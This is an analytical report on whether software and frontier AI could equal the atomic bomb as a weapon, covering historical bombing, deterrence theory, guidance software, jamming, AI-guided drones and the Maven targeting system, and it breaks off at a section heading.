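# Software-Driven Weapons and the Question of a Software Equivalent of the Atomic Bomb

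## What it would mean for software to equal the atomic bomb

Modern weapons depend on software, which steers missiles, sorts radar and camera images, and helps engineers design weapons. A *software-driven weapon* is one whose steering, choice of target or effect depends on code that its operators can change without changing the hardware. A cruise missile is one because a new file can give it a new route, but an ordinary rifle is not. A program that breaks into a power station and shuts it down also counts, although the attacker supplies only the code and the hardware belongs to the victim.

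Since 2023, some executives and officials have compared artificial intelligence with the atomic bomb. They usually mean *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write programs, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They do not all mean the same thing by the comparison, and most of them have an interest in selling or buying the technology.

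### Who makes the comparison

Alexander Karp is the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. The New York Times published his essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* in July 2023. The title refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Karp (2023) wrote that AI could shape the politics of this century as nuclear arms shaped those of the last. His argument was about military power in general. He argued that American engineers who refused military work were making a mistake, because hard power would rest on software and rivals would not pause to debate the ethics. He did not claim that a language model could destroy a city, and his main example of what the new models could do was GPT-4 explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.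 Karp acknowledged that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", since its customers use its software for target selection and mission planning.

Palantir went further in April 2026, when it posted 22 points on the social network X, condensed from a book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. The twelfth point of *The Technological Republic, in brief* declares that the atomic age is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." is about to begin. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. *Palantir* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW, interprets the point to mean that AI-based systems would replace nuclear weapons as the deterrent. The 22 points do not identify the systems or the harm they would threaten, so there is little in them to test.

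Critics of the statement focused mostly on its purpose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reported that Palantir was aiming its case for AI weapons at resistance among technology workers, who had pushed Google out of a Pentagon AI contract in 2018 that Palantir then took on. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, interpreted the message as saying that the future of the weapons business is software plus AI and that the government should buy a great deal of it from Palantir. Palantir's commercial interest does not make its claim false, but the company did not support the claim with an argument, and whether AI can replace nuclear deterrence remains an open question.

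John Ratcliffe, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, made a different comparison on 30 June 2026. According to the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he had discussed frontier models with the president's security and economic advisers, and thought it fair to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He did not specify which capabilities, but the passage follows one on defending infrastructure and military command systems against intrusion, which suggests that he meant hacking. Earlier in the speech he had called the drones in Ukraine low-cost killing machines, but he used the nuclear comparison only for the models. He was speaking as a customer to technology suppliers, and much of the speech was about how the agency had cut its purchasing times and wanted more of their products.

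The most specific version came from Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360. On 24 June 2026, he told a conference in Beijing that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was a "cyber nuclear weapon". Anthropic had given more than 40 organisations, none of them Chinese, access to a preview of Mythos so that they could strengthen their defences. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhou wanted a domestic equivalent to give China a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", similar to the deterrence between nuclear-armed states.

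In *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), Zhou starts from vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. Finding a good one used to take skilled people months or years, and one could sell for millions of dollars on the black market. Zhou said that Mythos works a hundred times faster and can write the exploit, the code that makes use of the flaw. Citing unnamed estimates, he said it may use less than $1,000 of computing for each valuable flaw. He argued that the ability to discover vulnerabilities might in future provide strategic deterrence, as nuclear weapons once did, because a rival cannot know which flaws the other side has found or how many. Zhou was launching a product that day. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), which carries a disclaimer marking it as company publicity, presents 360's own vulnerability-finding system as China's Mythos. The company also has a political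 position to defend. According to The News International's *New AI weapon?* (2026), it is on an American blacklist over alleged ties to the Chinese military and intelligence services, which it denies.

Karp wrote in 2023 about software that helps armies find and kill their enemies. Palantir's later statement was about deterrence, while Zhou, and probably Ratcliffe, meant breaking into computers. None of them estimated how many people an AI weapon would kill, though the death toll is what most people first associate with the atomic bomb.

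### What the bomb did in 1945

On 6 August 1945 an American B-29 dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Its yield was an estimated 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT, according to a document in the National Security Archive's collection. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government body set up to study the results of the air war, sent investigators to the city and reported in 1946 that the bomb had flattened more than four square miles. About 245,000 people were in Hiroshima after wartime evacuations, and the Survey estimated that the bomb killed 60,000 to 70,000 of them and injured another 50,000.

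Other counts are much higher. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) reviewed the estimates made since 1945 and noted that they differ by a factor of about two. An excerpt from his article on the history site Bunk groups the Hiroshima estimates into two clusters, with around 70,000 dead in those that go back to the 1940s and around 140,000 in those that follow a 1977 re-estimation. A round figure of 100,000 falls between the two.

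Five months earlier, one night of conventional firebombing had killed roughly as many people as the first atomic bomb. On the night of 9 March 1945, some 280 B-29s dropped incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The Strategic Bombing Survey put the casualties at about 185,000, including the injured. Estimates of the dead alone usually run from about 80,000 to 100,000 or somewhat more. A death toll of this size therefore does not by itself explain why the atomic bomb began a new age of warfare when the Tokyo raid had not.

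Part of the explanation is the effort that each attack took. The Survey calculated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima with conventional weapons would have required 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of bombs. It may look odd that 2,100 tons could do the work of 15,000, but a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on ground that it has already destroyed. The radius of destruction by blast grows only with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power:

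area ∝ energy^(2/3)

By this rule, 15,000 tons of TNT in one place flatten about as much ground as 600 one-ton bombs spread evenly over a city, since 15,000^(2/3) is about 608. The atomic bomb was inefficient as an explosive, but its advantage was that one aircraft could carry it. An air force that had needed hundreds of bombers to destroy one city could now send each of them to a different city. The Survey's staff concluded in their recommendations, reprinted in *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, that with enough atomic bombs, the B-29s already based in the Mariana Islands could have destroyed every Japanese city of more than 30,000 people in a single day.

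The change also meant that air defence could no longer rely on attrition, as it always had. On 28 August 1944, a record day, British defences shot down 97 of the 101 German V-1 flying bombs that approached England. London could absorb the four that got through, but four atomic bombs would have wrecked the city. Warning people also became harder. At Hiroshima the authorities sounded an alert but then gave the all-clear because they saw so few planes, and people were outdoors when the bomb went off.

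Shelter did save lives at Nagasaki. About 400 people were in the city's tunnel shelters, and everyone who was back from the entrances survived, even almost directly under the explosion. The tunnels had room for roughly 100,000, and the Survey concluded that a proper alarm would have substantially lowered the death toll there. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, later objected that early nuclear theorists had generalised from two flimsy cities, and that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little to a hardened target. The claim that the bomb had no effective answer should therefore be limited to attacks on cities whose people were going about their day, as most city residents are most of the time.

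Finally, the bomb was scarce. It needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and most of the roughly $2 billion that the United States spent on the wartime project went into the plants that made these materials. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly all that the country had produced by then. Once software exists, copying it costs almost nothing. Zhou said that the flaws hackers exploit had been hard to find for thirty years and that AI was ending the shortage. This weakens his nuclear comparison, because if ordinary people will soon hold the capability, as he also predicted, it will be hard for any state to treat it as a strategic reserve. Scarcity kept the number of countries with atomic bombs small enough for each to watch the others.

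### How destruction became political power

The first serious attempt to work out what this meant for strategy came within months, in *The Absolute Weapon*, a volume of essays edited by Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale University. In his own essay, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) conceded that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as well. He thought the essential change was that the bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". The destruction might now be over in days, whereas earlier bombing campaigns had needed years and a long struggle for control of the air, during which each side could adapt, build more fighters or sue for peace.

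Oppenheimer had concluded that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors and that surprise was as much a part of it as its radioactive core. Brodie answered that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A state gains little by striking first if it expects to lose its own cities hours or days later, and no victory would be worth that loss. Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it is enough, or even just the belief that there is one; in Brodie's words, "The prediction is more important than the fact." From this he drew his best-known conclusion, that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must now be to avert them.

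The argument rests on two assumptions that matter for software. Brodie assumed first that the victim would know who had attacked. He thought the opposite view almost too preposterous to answer, since there were only two or three great powers and no one starts a war without visible hostility beforehand. He also assumed that each side would know roughly what weapons the other had. He wrote that the American monopoly was bound to be short, but that a *concealed* monopoly, in which one state secretly kept bombs that the others had given up, would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable. Zhou's account of Mythos comes close to that case. He was alarmed that one side might be collecting flaws in the other's systems while the other could not tell. Brodie would have seen this as a reason for fear and a poor foundation for stable deterrence.

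Thomas Schelling, an American economist and game theorist, set out a theory of threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He distinguished brute force, which means taking what one wants, from coercion, which means making an opponent hand it over to avoid being hurt. For most of history, an army had to beat the opposing army before it could do as it liked with the people behind it. Nuclear weapons removed that step, so a state could threaten an enemy's population without having won a battle, even if it was losing. Karp quotes Schelling's summary, "The power to hurt is bargaining power", and his condition that violence must be anticipated to coerce. Yet at the end of the same essay, Karp describes the capabilities of AI as "far less visible" than those of the bomb and equally significant. On Schelling's account, the lower visibility is a problem for the claim of equal significance, because an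 opponent will not change course over a capability it cannot see.

The atomic bomb was easy to demonstrate. In the summer of 1946 the United States exploded two among a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, in front of invited observers. Each test used up a bomb, but the observers did not learn how to stop another one, so the threat was just as strong afterwards.

It is not clear how much the threat of further atomic attacks contributed to Japan's surrender in 1945. Japan's inner war council had been split three against three over the terms of surrender, and the Strategic Bombing Survey found that it remained split after Hiroshima and after the Soviet Union entered the war. The bomb created urgency, and the prime minister used the fear of further atomic attacks to bring in the emperor, who decided to surrender. In the Survey's opinion, Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945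 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion, but historians have disputed this ever since. Because Japan had already lost control of its own skies, the case is limited evidence of what a new weapon could do to a rival at full strength.

### Whether code could be a weapon of mass destruction

In August 1948, a United Nations commission on conventional armaments defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, weapons that spread radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a destructive effect comparable to theirs. The commission wanted to establish which weapons were outside its remit, so the definition by itself bans nothing, but diplomats still use it.

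The clause about future weapons classifies them by their effect, regardless of how they work. On that reading, code could qualify. If a program opened the gates of a dam and drowned a city, it would be strange to exclude it because it was not a physical object. But the definition concerns the characteristics of the weapon, and the destructive effect of code depends almost entirely on the system it runs on. The same intrusion tool might stop one hospital's billing system and another's ventilators. A nuclear bomb needs an aircraft or a missile to carry it, but the bomb itself produces the explosion.

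The definition should probably be applied to whole systems. A fleet of armed drones, including its software, would meet it if the fleet could kill on the scale of Hiroshima. A frontier model that helped someone design a pathogen would not need to meet it separately, because the pathogen is already on the list and the model would be a means of making it. Whether a purely digital attack met the definition would depend on the victim's dams, power grids and hospitals, so the answer could change from year to year even if the code stayed the same. The definition also does not cover deterrence or the balance between states, which Palantir and Zhou were discussing.

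### Four tests

Comparable destruction is thus only one of the ways in which software might equal the bomb, and the history above suggests four tests.

The first is *scale*, meaning that a single use kills about 100,000 people. A single use means one decision to attack, carried out as one operation, however many machines take part. Deaths in the following weeks and months count if the attack caused them, as they do in the estimates for Hiroshima, where many people died later of burns and radiation. The threshold is not high by the standards of later arsenals. The document in the National Security Archive describes an imagined Soviet attack on the United States in 1961 in which 553 weapons kill an estimated 50 million Americans, though that is only about 90,000 per weapon.

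*Certainty* means that the weapon works within hours against a warned defender. A warned defender knows that such an attack is possible and has had time to take the usual precautions, such as shelters, fighter patrols or software updates, but need not know the day or the target. The limit of hours follows from Brodie's point about time, since a slow attack leaves room to repair, adapt and negotiate. Hiroshima did not strictly show that the bomb meets this standard, because the city's people had just heard the all-clear. The case that the bomb meets it rests on the failure of attrition as a defence, and is stronger for cities than for bunkers.

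A weapon passes the test of *coercion* if its owner can convince an opponent of the threat and still have a working weapon afterward. The United States did this with its atomic tests at Bikini. This is harder with a secret flaw in a rival's software, because proving that the flaw exists may give the rival all it needs to fix it.

The last test is *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could defeat any rival, including nuclear-armed ones, without unacceptable losses. This is by far the hardest test to pass, and the atomic bomb passes it only in special circumstances, if at all. Three historical cases show how results can differ from one test to another.

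| Case | Scale | Certainty | Coercion | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire raid on Tokyo, March 1945 | Pass | Fail: results varied greatly from city to city | Pass: the bombers could return | Fail: the raid depended on an air superiority already won |
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | Pass | Pass against cities | Pass | Doubtful: no rival had the bomb, but the stockpile was small |
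| Two rivals that can each retaliate with nuclear weapons | Pass | Pass against cities | Pass | Fail: the winner would lose its own cities |

The entry on certainty for Tokyo is based on a comparison with Yokohama in the Survey's report. A single raid destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama, a city of 900,000, in less than an hour, but killed fewer than 5,000 people. Firebombing reliably burned buildings, but the number of people it killed depended on wind, warning and escape routes, so a planner could not count on a raid killing as many people as the one on Tokyo.

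If nuclear weapons fail the fourth test whenever both sides have them, software that passed it would go beyond the atomic bomb, because it would undo the stalemate that atomic bombs created. Karp's talk of hard power vaguely suggests software of this kind. Palantir's new era of deterrence requires only software that passes the third test and can do enough harm to be worth threatening. Zhou's claim depends on the second and third tests. His cyber weapon would have to work against a defender who is repairing the same flaws, perhaps with a similar model, and China or the United States would have to show it to the other without revealing how it works.

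## How software guides a weapon to its target

The Hiroshima bomb was unguided, but its yield was 15 kilotons, so a miss of a few hundred metres made little difference. Most guided weapons in use today carry between a kilogram and a few hundred kilograms of explosive. They therefore have to land close to their targets, and they depend on software to do so.

### The guidance loop

Engineers use the term *guidance, navigation and control* for the software that works out where a flying weapon is, where it should go and how to move its fins or motors to get there. The software repeats these steps many times a second.

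Each pass begins with measurements. Accelerometers and gyroscopes, which make up an inertial measurement unit, sense changes in speed and direction without an outside signal. A satellite receiver calculates position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Some weapons also carry a radar or a camera that observes the target.

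The software then estimates position and speed. It can add up the measured accelerations to get speed, and add up the speeds to get position, but small errors add up as well. An accelerometer that is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten, because the position error grows with the square of the time. Positions from satellite navigation vary slightly from one moment to the next but do not drift in this way. The software therefore combines the two estimates and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time.

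Next, a guidance rule turns the estimate into a correction. For a fixed target, the software can predict where the weapon would land on its present course and steer to reduce the miss. For a moving target, many missiles use a rule familiar to sailors, that two ships will collide if the bearing between them stays constant while the distance shrinks. The missile turns to hold the bearing steady, so it meets the target at its future position instead of chasing it from behind.

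Finally, the control software converts the correction into movements of the fins or changes in motor speed. Wind and imperfect fins leave some error, which the next pass through the loop corrects, so no single correction has to be exact. But the loop can correct only errors that its sensors detect. For example, if the satellite receiver supplies a false position, the software will steer the weapon to the wrong place.

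The American Excalibur, a simple example, is a finned 155-millimetre artillery shell that glides to a set of coordinates using GPS and an inertial unit. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported its accuracy as better than 10 metres.

### How accuracy replaces explosive power

The usual measure of accuracy is the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the shots land. If shots scatter around the aim point in a bell curve that is equally wide in all directions, the chance that one of them lands within a distance r is:

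hit probability = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)^2)

Suppose a shell must land within 10 metres of its target. With a CEP of 100 metres, r/CEP is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so each shot has about a 0.7 percent chance of a hit. With a CEP of 5 metres, r/CEP is 2 and its square is 4, so the chance is about 94 percent. A gunner would need 400 shots from the less accurate weapon to have the same chance of at least one hit as with a single shot from the more accurate one.

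Armies without accurate weapons do fire on this scale. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) cites a journalist who saw a Russian battery fire 480 unguided rockets at a single position in 2022. Soviet planners worked from tables that listed how many guns and rounds each type of target required.

For hardened targets, such as the concrete silos that protect nuclear missiles, the size of the explosion also matters. The cube-root rule for blast applies here too, so yield^(1/3) can take the place of r in the hit formula. The chance of destroying the target then depends on a single quantity:

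lethality = yield^(2/3) / CEP^2

Halving the CEP multiplies this quantity by four. Achieving the same increase with a larger explosion requires eight times the yield, because 8^(2/3) = 4. According to Scientific American (1983), a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American silo to destroy it. A warhead of that yield with a CEP of 300 metres would have had an even chance of destroying the silo. To raise that chance to 94 percent, its designers could either halve the CEP to 150 metres or increase the yield to four megatons.

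If a weapon were accurate enough, it would not need a nuclear explosion. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, examined this possibility for American, Russian and Chinese silos. He compared the ground shock from nuclear explosions with that from conventional bombs that burrow into the earth, and calculated how close a conventional bomb would have to land to disable the missile inside a silo.

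It is less clear that accurate weapons have replaced large quantities of explosive on the battlefield. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared Russian shelling with strikes by the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Over about 130 weeks, weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have less shelling, with correlations of around −0.3 in three sectors of the front. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also tested whether the Lancet strikes came before the drops in shelling, but the effect was too small to be statistically significant. Russia also kept increasing its shell production, so the Lancet may have made up for a shortage of shells more than it reduced the need for them.

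### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a small software error kept an American Patriot anti-missile battery from engaging an Iraqi Scud at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that another 97 people were wounded and that the battery never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the way the system's computer handled time.

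The Patriot tracked targets in a loop much like the one that steers a missile. Its radar detected an object, and the software used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would be next. The system then processed radar reflections only from that area, called the *range gate*. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and used its new position to make the next prediction.

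The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system was switched on. To make a prediction, the software had to convert this count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was 0.3433 seconds. A Scud flew at about five times the speed of sound, and the GAO calculated that this error shifted the gate by 687 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, but the system lost its targets after about 20, when the gate had shifted by 137 metres.

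The error had mattered less in the role the Patriot was designed for. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move to a new site every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, crews left it running in one place and used it against much faster targets.

The army knew of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot project office received data from Israeli crews, whose external recorders had shown that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using such recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The project office released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset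 the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport by air and road had taken ten days.

### Jamming

An opponent can also cause errors deliberately. Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, which is called *jamming*. *Spoofing* means sending false signals that the receiver mistakes for real ones. A jammed weapon has to rely on its inertial unit, whose errors build up until impact, so it will usually miss by more if it loses the satellite signals early in a long flight than if it loses them near the end.

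Excalibur's record in Ukraine is the best documented example. Its hit rate fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August, according to a Kyiv Post summary of American press reports on confidential Ukrainian assessments. The assessments covered nearly 3,000 shells on three fronts, although the data for the later months were incomplete. If a hit meant landing within 10 metres, the decline would correspond to a rise in the CEP from about 9 metres to about 33. In practice, some shells probably flew normally while others missed by much more.

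Two artillery commanders told The New York Times, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2024), that Ukraine's military had stopped using the affected weapons, which included Excalibur and a ground-launched glide bomb. The halt may not have been complete, since Kaushal and Cranny-Evans still list Excalibur among Ukraine's weapons against Russian artillery at the end of 2023. Defence Blog reported that Kyiv had urgently asked the Pentagon for upgrades.

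One way to counter jamming is to use a better antenna. An antenna with several elements can combine their signals so that those from a jammer's direction largely cancel out, and more elements let it block more jammers at once. Russia puts such antennas, called Kometa, on the kits that turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided glide bombs. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026), the Kometa had four elements until early 2024, then eight, and twelve by April 2025. Ukrainian intelligence believes a 16-element version is now in mass production.

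The Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua tried to measure the effect by counting craters in satellite images. In an image from June 2025 it found 704 craters, of which 285 lay outside open fields, where troops and buildings are more likely to be. Bombs falling at random would have left about 218 there, so the actual number was 1.3 times as high. On another part of the front, between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to 3.5. It fell slightly over those months, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were adapting. Militarnyi notes that the researchers did not know where the Russians had been aiming. The 2025 and 2026 figures also come from different sectors, so some of the increase may reflect the terrain or the choice of targets.

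A bomb can become more accurate and still miss often. *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* (Aris, 2026) argued that Russia fires so many of them, 8,385 in July 2026 alone, that hitting a particular target does not matter. Russia has also made up for poor accuracy with more explosive power, by fitting guidance kits to bombs of up to 3,000 kilograms, which can bring down a building even when they miss it. This is inefficient, because six times the explosive gives only about 1.8 times the radius of destruction.

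### Steering by camera after the link is lost

Small attack drones have a different weakness, which is their radio link. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by watching live video from its camera, so jamming the link stops the pilot from steering. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. In April 2026, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of fibre-optic drones at 32 percent on the Ukrainian side and 24 percent on the Russian side.

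The alternative is to run the last part of the guidance loop on the drone. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and marks it. Software on a small onboard computer then finds the same object in each new image and steers the drone to keep it in view until impact. This *terminal guidance* needs neither satellites nor a signal from the pilot.

Automatic guidance over the last stretch of a drone's flight works partly because many jammers are close to the target and have a short range. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the American think tank CSIS in March 2025, gives a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres for the portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment. According to RBC-Ukraine, the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. The pilot can therefore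 mark the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. For jammers with a longer range, which are harder to evade this way, CSIS describes a module with a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area and the pilot can steer it again.

Published hit rates come from sources of very different quality. The Christian Science Monitor carried estimates that a Ukrainian official gave to Reuters in July 2024, including a forecast for AI-guided drones. CSIS based its figures on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Aviation Week's June 2026 article, *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, took its figure from the president of Shield AI, an American company that sells autonomy software. RBC-Ukraine repeated TFL-1 test results reported by the French newspaper Le Monde.

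| Source | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Official's estimate and forecast, 2024 |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews, 2025 |
| RBC-Ukraine | Not given | 10 out of 10 | First test launches |
| Aviation Week | Not given | 75% or more | Seller's statement, 2026 |

None of these is a controlled comparison, in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software. Ten hits in ten launches is also a small sample, and a drone with a true hit rate of 74 percent would hit all ten about one time in twenty. CSIS summarised its figures as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent, but from 10 percent the gain would be at least sevenfold. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to the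 same interviews, so their gain would be less than threefold. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from supplying skill that most pilots lack. Interviewees also told CSIS that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which roughly matches the hit rates.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported that Ukraine adopted this technology on a large scale for FPV drones in 2025. Longer-range drones followed, and in spring 2026 they began hitting supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Russian developers announced in May 2025 that a light attack drone with its own homing system had entered serial production, according to the think tank ISW.

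People still do most of the flying. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described Ukrainian pilots steering by hand while neural networks handled the final approach. CSIS also found that the software reliably reached a tank but often could not hit its weakest point. Smaller and faster targets are harder still. Lange (2026), who tests such systems, wrote that most demonstrations of drones built to ram other drones score few or no hits, because cheap cameras and control software easily lose a small object at hundreds of kilometres an hour. The high hit rates against vehicles therefore should not be assumed for small, fast targets.

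### Why updates decide whether a weapon keeps working

A guided weapon depends on assumptions about its surroundings, such as which frequencies are free and what a tank looks like from above. An opponent can make many of these assumptions false within weeks. Near Pokrovsk in 2024, Russian forces attacked with drones on a frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that several villages fell before the defenders adapted.

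The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rare, and the drone could not switch frequencies. Russian jamming cut the drone's radio links in 2022, which damaged Skydio's reputation in Ukraine. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to the country while they developed a successor that could resist jamming and fly without GPS.

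Software can change much faster. According to UNITED24 Media, users can update the TFL-1 in minutes, and a complete drone with the module costs $448. Ukrainian companies train small image-recognition models on limited numbers of pictures so that they can retrain them when the Russians introduce new camouflage or decoys. CSIS also found that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, while encryption makes its software much harder to copy. AI models that write code may make software updates faster still.

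But software cannot fix everything. A radio that works on only one frequency needs replacing, and Russia's glide bombs seem to have recovered mainly because of new antennas, which factories took months to supply. An update also has to reach the weapon, as the army found at Dhahran.

This matters for the test of certainty, which requires a weapon to work within hours against a warned defender. Excalibur performed well in January 2023 and poorly seven months later, although the shell had not changed. A planner therefore cannot rely on past hit rates, and a state that keeps a guided weapon in reserve may discover only on the day of use that the opponent can counter it. The atomic bomb did not depend on precise guidance, since an aircraft that got within a few hundred metres of the aim point could still destroy the city.

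### Precision and killing on a large scale

Precision makes each weapon more effective, but it can increase mass killing only so far. Once the hit rate approaches 100 percent, better guidance adds little, and the warhead still destroys only what is near it. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent lets an attacker score the same number of hits with one fifth as many weapons. That is a large gain for an army, but it is small compared with that of the atomic bomb, which let one aircraft do as much damage as 220.

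The attacks that killed the most people in 1945 did not require much accuracy. The bombers over Tokyo started fires that spread by themselves. Scientific American noted that accuracy in nuclear weapons is decisive against a silo but not particularly important against a city. Better guidance can even reduce deaths, if it lets an army hit one building instead of destroying the whole street.

In Ukraine, precision has not produced a decisive advantage either. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans concluded that Russia had greatly improved its ability to find and hit small targets but was struggling to turn this into breakthroughs. Russia also kept up its bombardment. During 2024 it dropped more than 40,000 glide bombs and, with the help of North Korean ammunition, fired as many as 45,000 artillery rounds a day. An attacker whose weapons each kill a handful of people would need to find and hit tens of thousands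 of targets to match the death toll at Hiroshima, however good the guidance.

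## How software finds and selects targets

Armies have long collected more pictures than their analysts could search for targets. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one person would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports this estimate and adds that some American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

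The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software examine surveillance imagery before people do. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program from Palantir in which staff can find a target, choose a weapon and order the strike. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number at over 100,000 in September 2026.

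### One target, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose an enemy parks a truck carrying anti-aircraft missiles at the edge of a town. A satellite photographs the truck, a drone films it, and a listening post picks up its radar. All of this goes into Maven. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Analysts used to collect such material from separate systems, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said they spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

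Image-recognition models then search the pictures for military equipment. Engineers train a model on labelled images, and it scores each object by how closely it resembles, say, a missile launcher. If the score passes a set threshold, a yellow box appears around the object on the analyst's screen. A lower threshold would flag more launchers but also more cranes and fuel tankers.

An analyst has to decide whether the box contains a launcher. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since. Combining sources also helps, because a truck-shaped object that emits the radar signal of a missile battery is unlikely to be a crane.

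Next, staff check whether they may lawfully attack the truck. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, CENTCOM's intelligence directorate keeps a database of thousands of potential targets and "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The software can then rank the remaining targets by type and importance. It also proposes aircraft or other units for the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and time to reach the target. A specialist called a weaponeer chooses a munition to suit the target, such as a bunker-buster for a buried command post.

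Humans still approve strikes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes software that sends each strike request to the chain of command for approval. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop).

After the strike, analysts assess the damage in three stages. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Maven can use damage reports to produce a new target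 list within minutes.

The military selects buildings and bases more slowly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that CENTCOM maintains a list of such targets that has grown over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. People recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. By his account, the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets like the truck, and much less for sites already on the list.

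### How much work Maven saves

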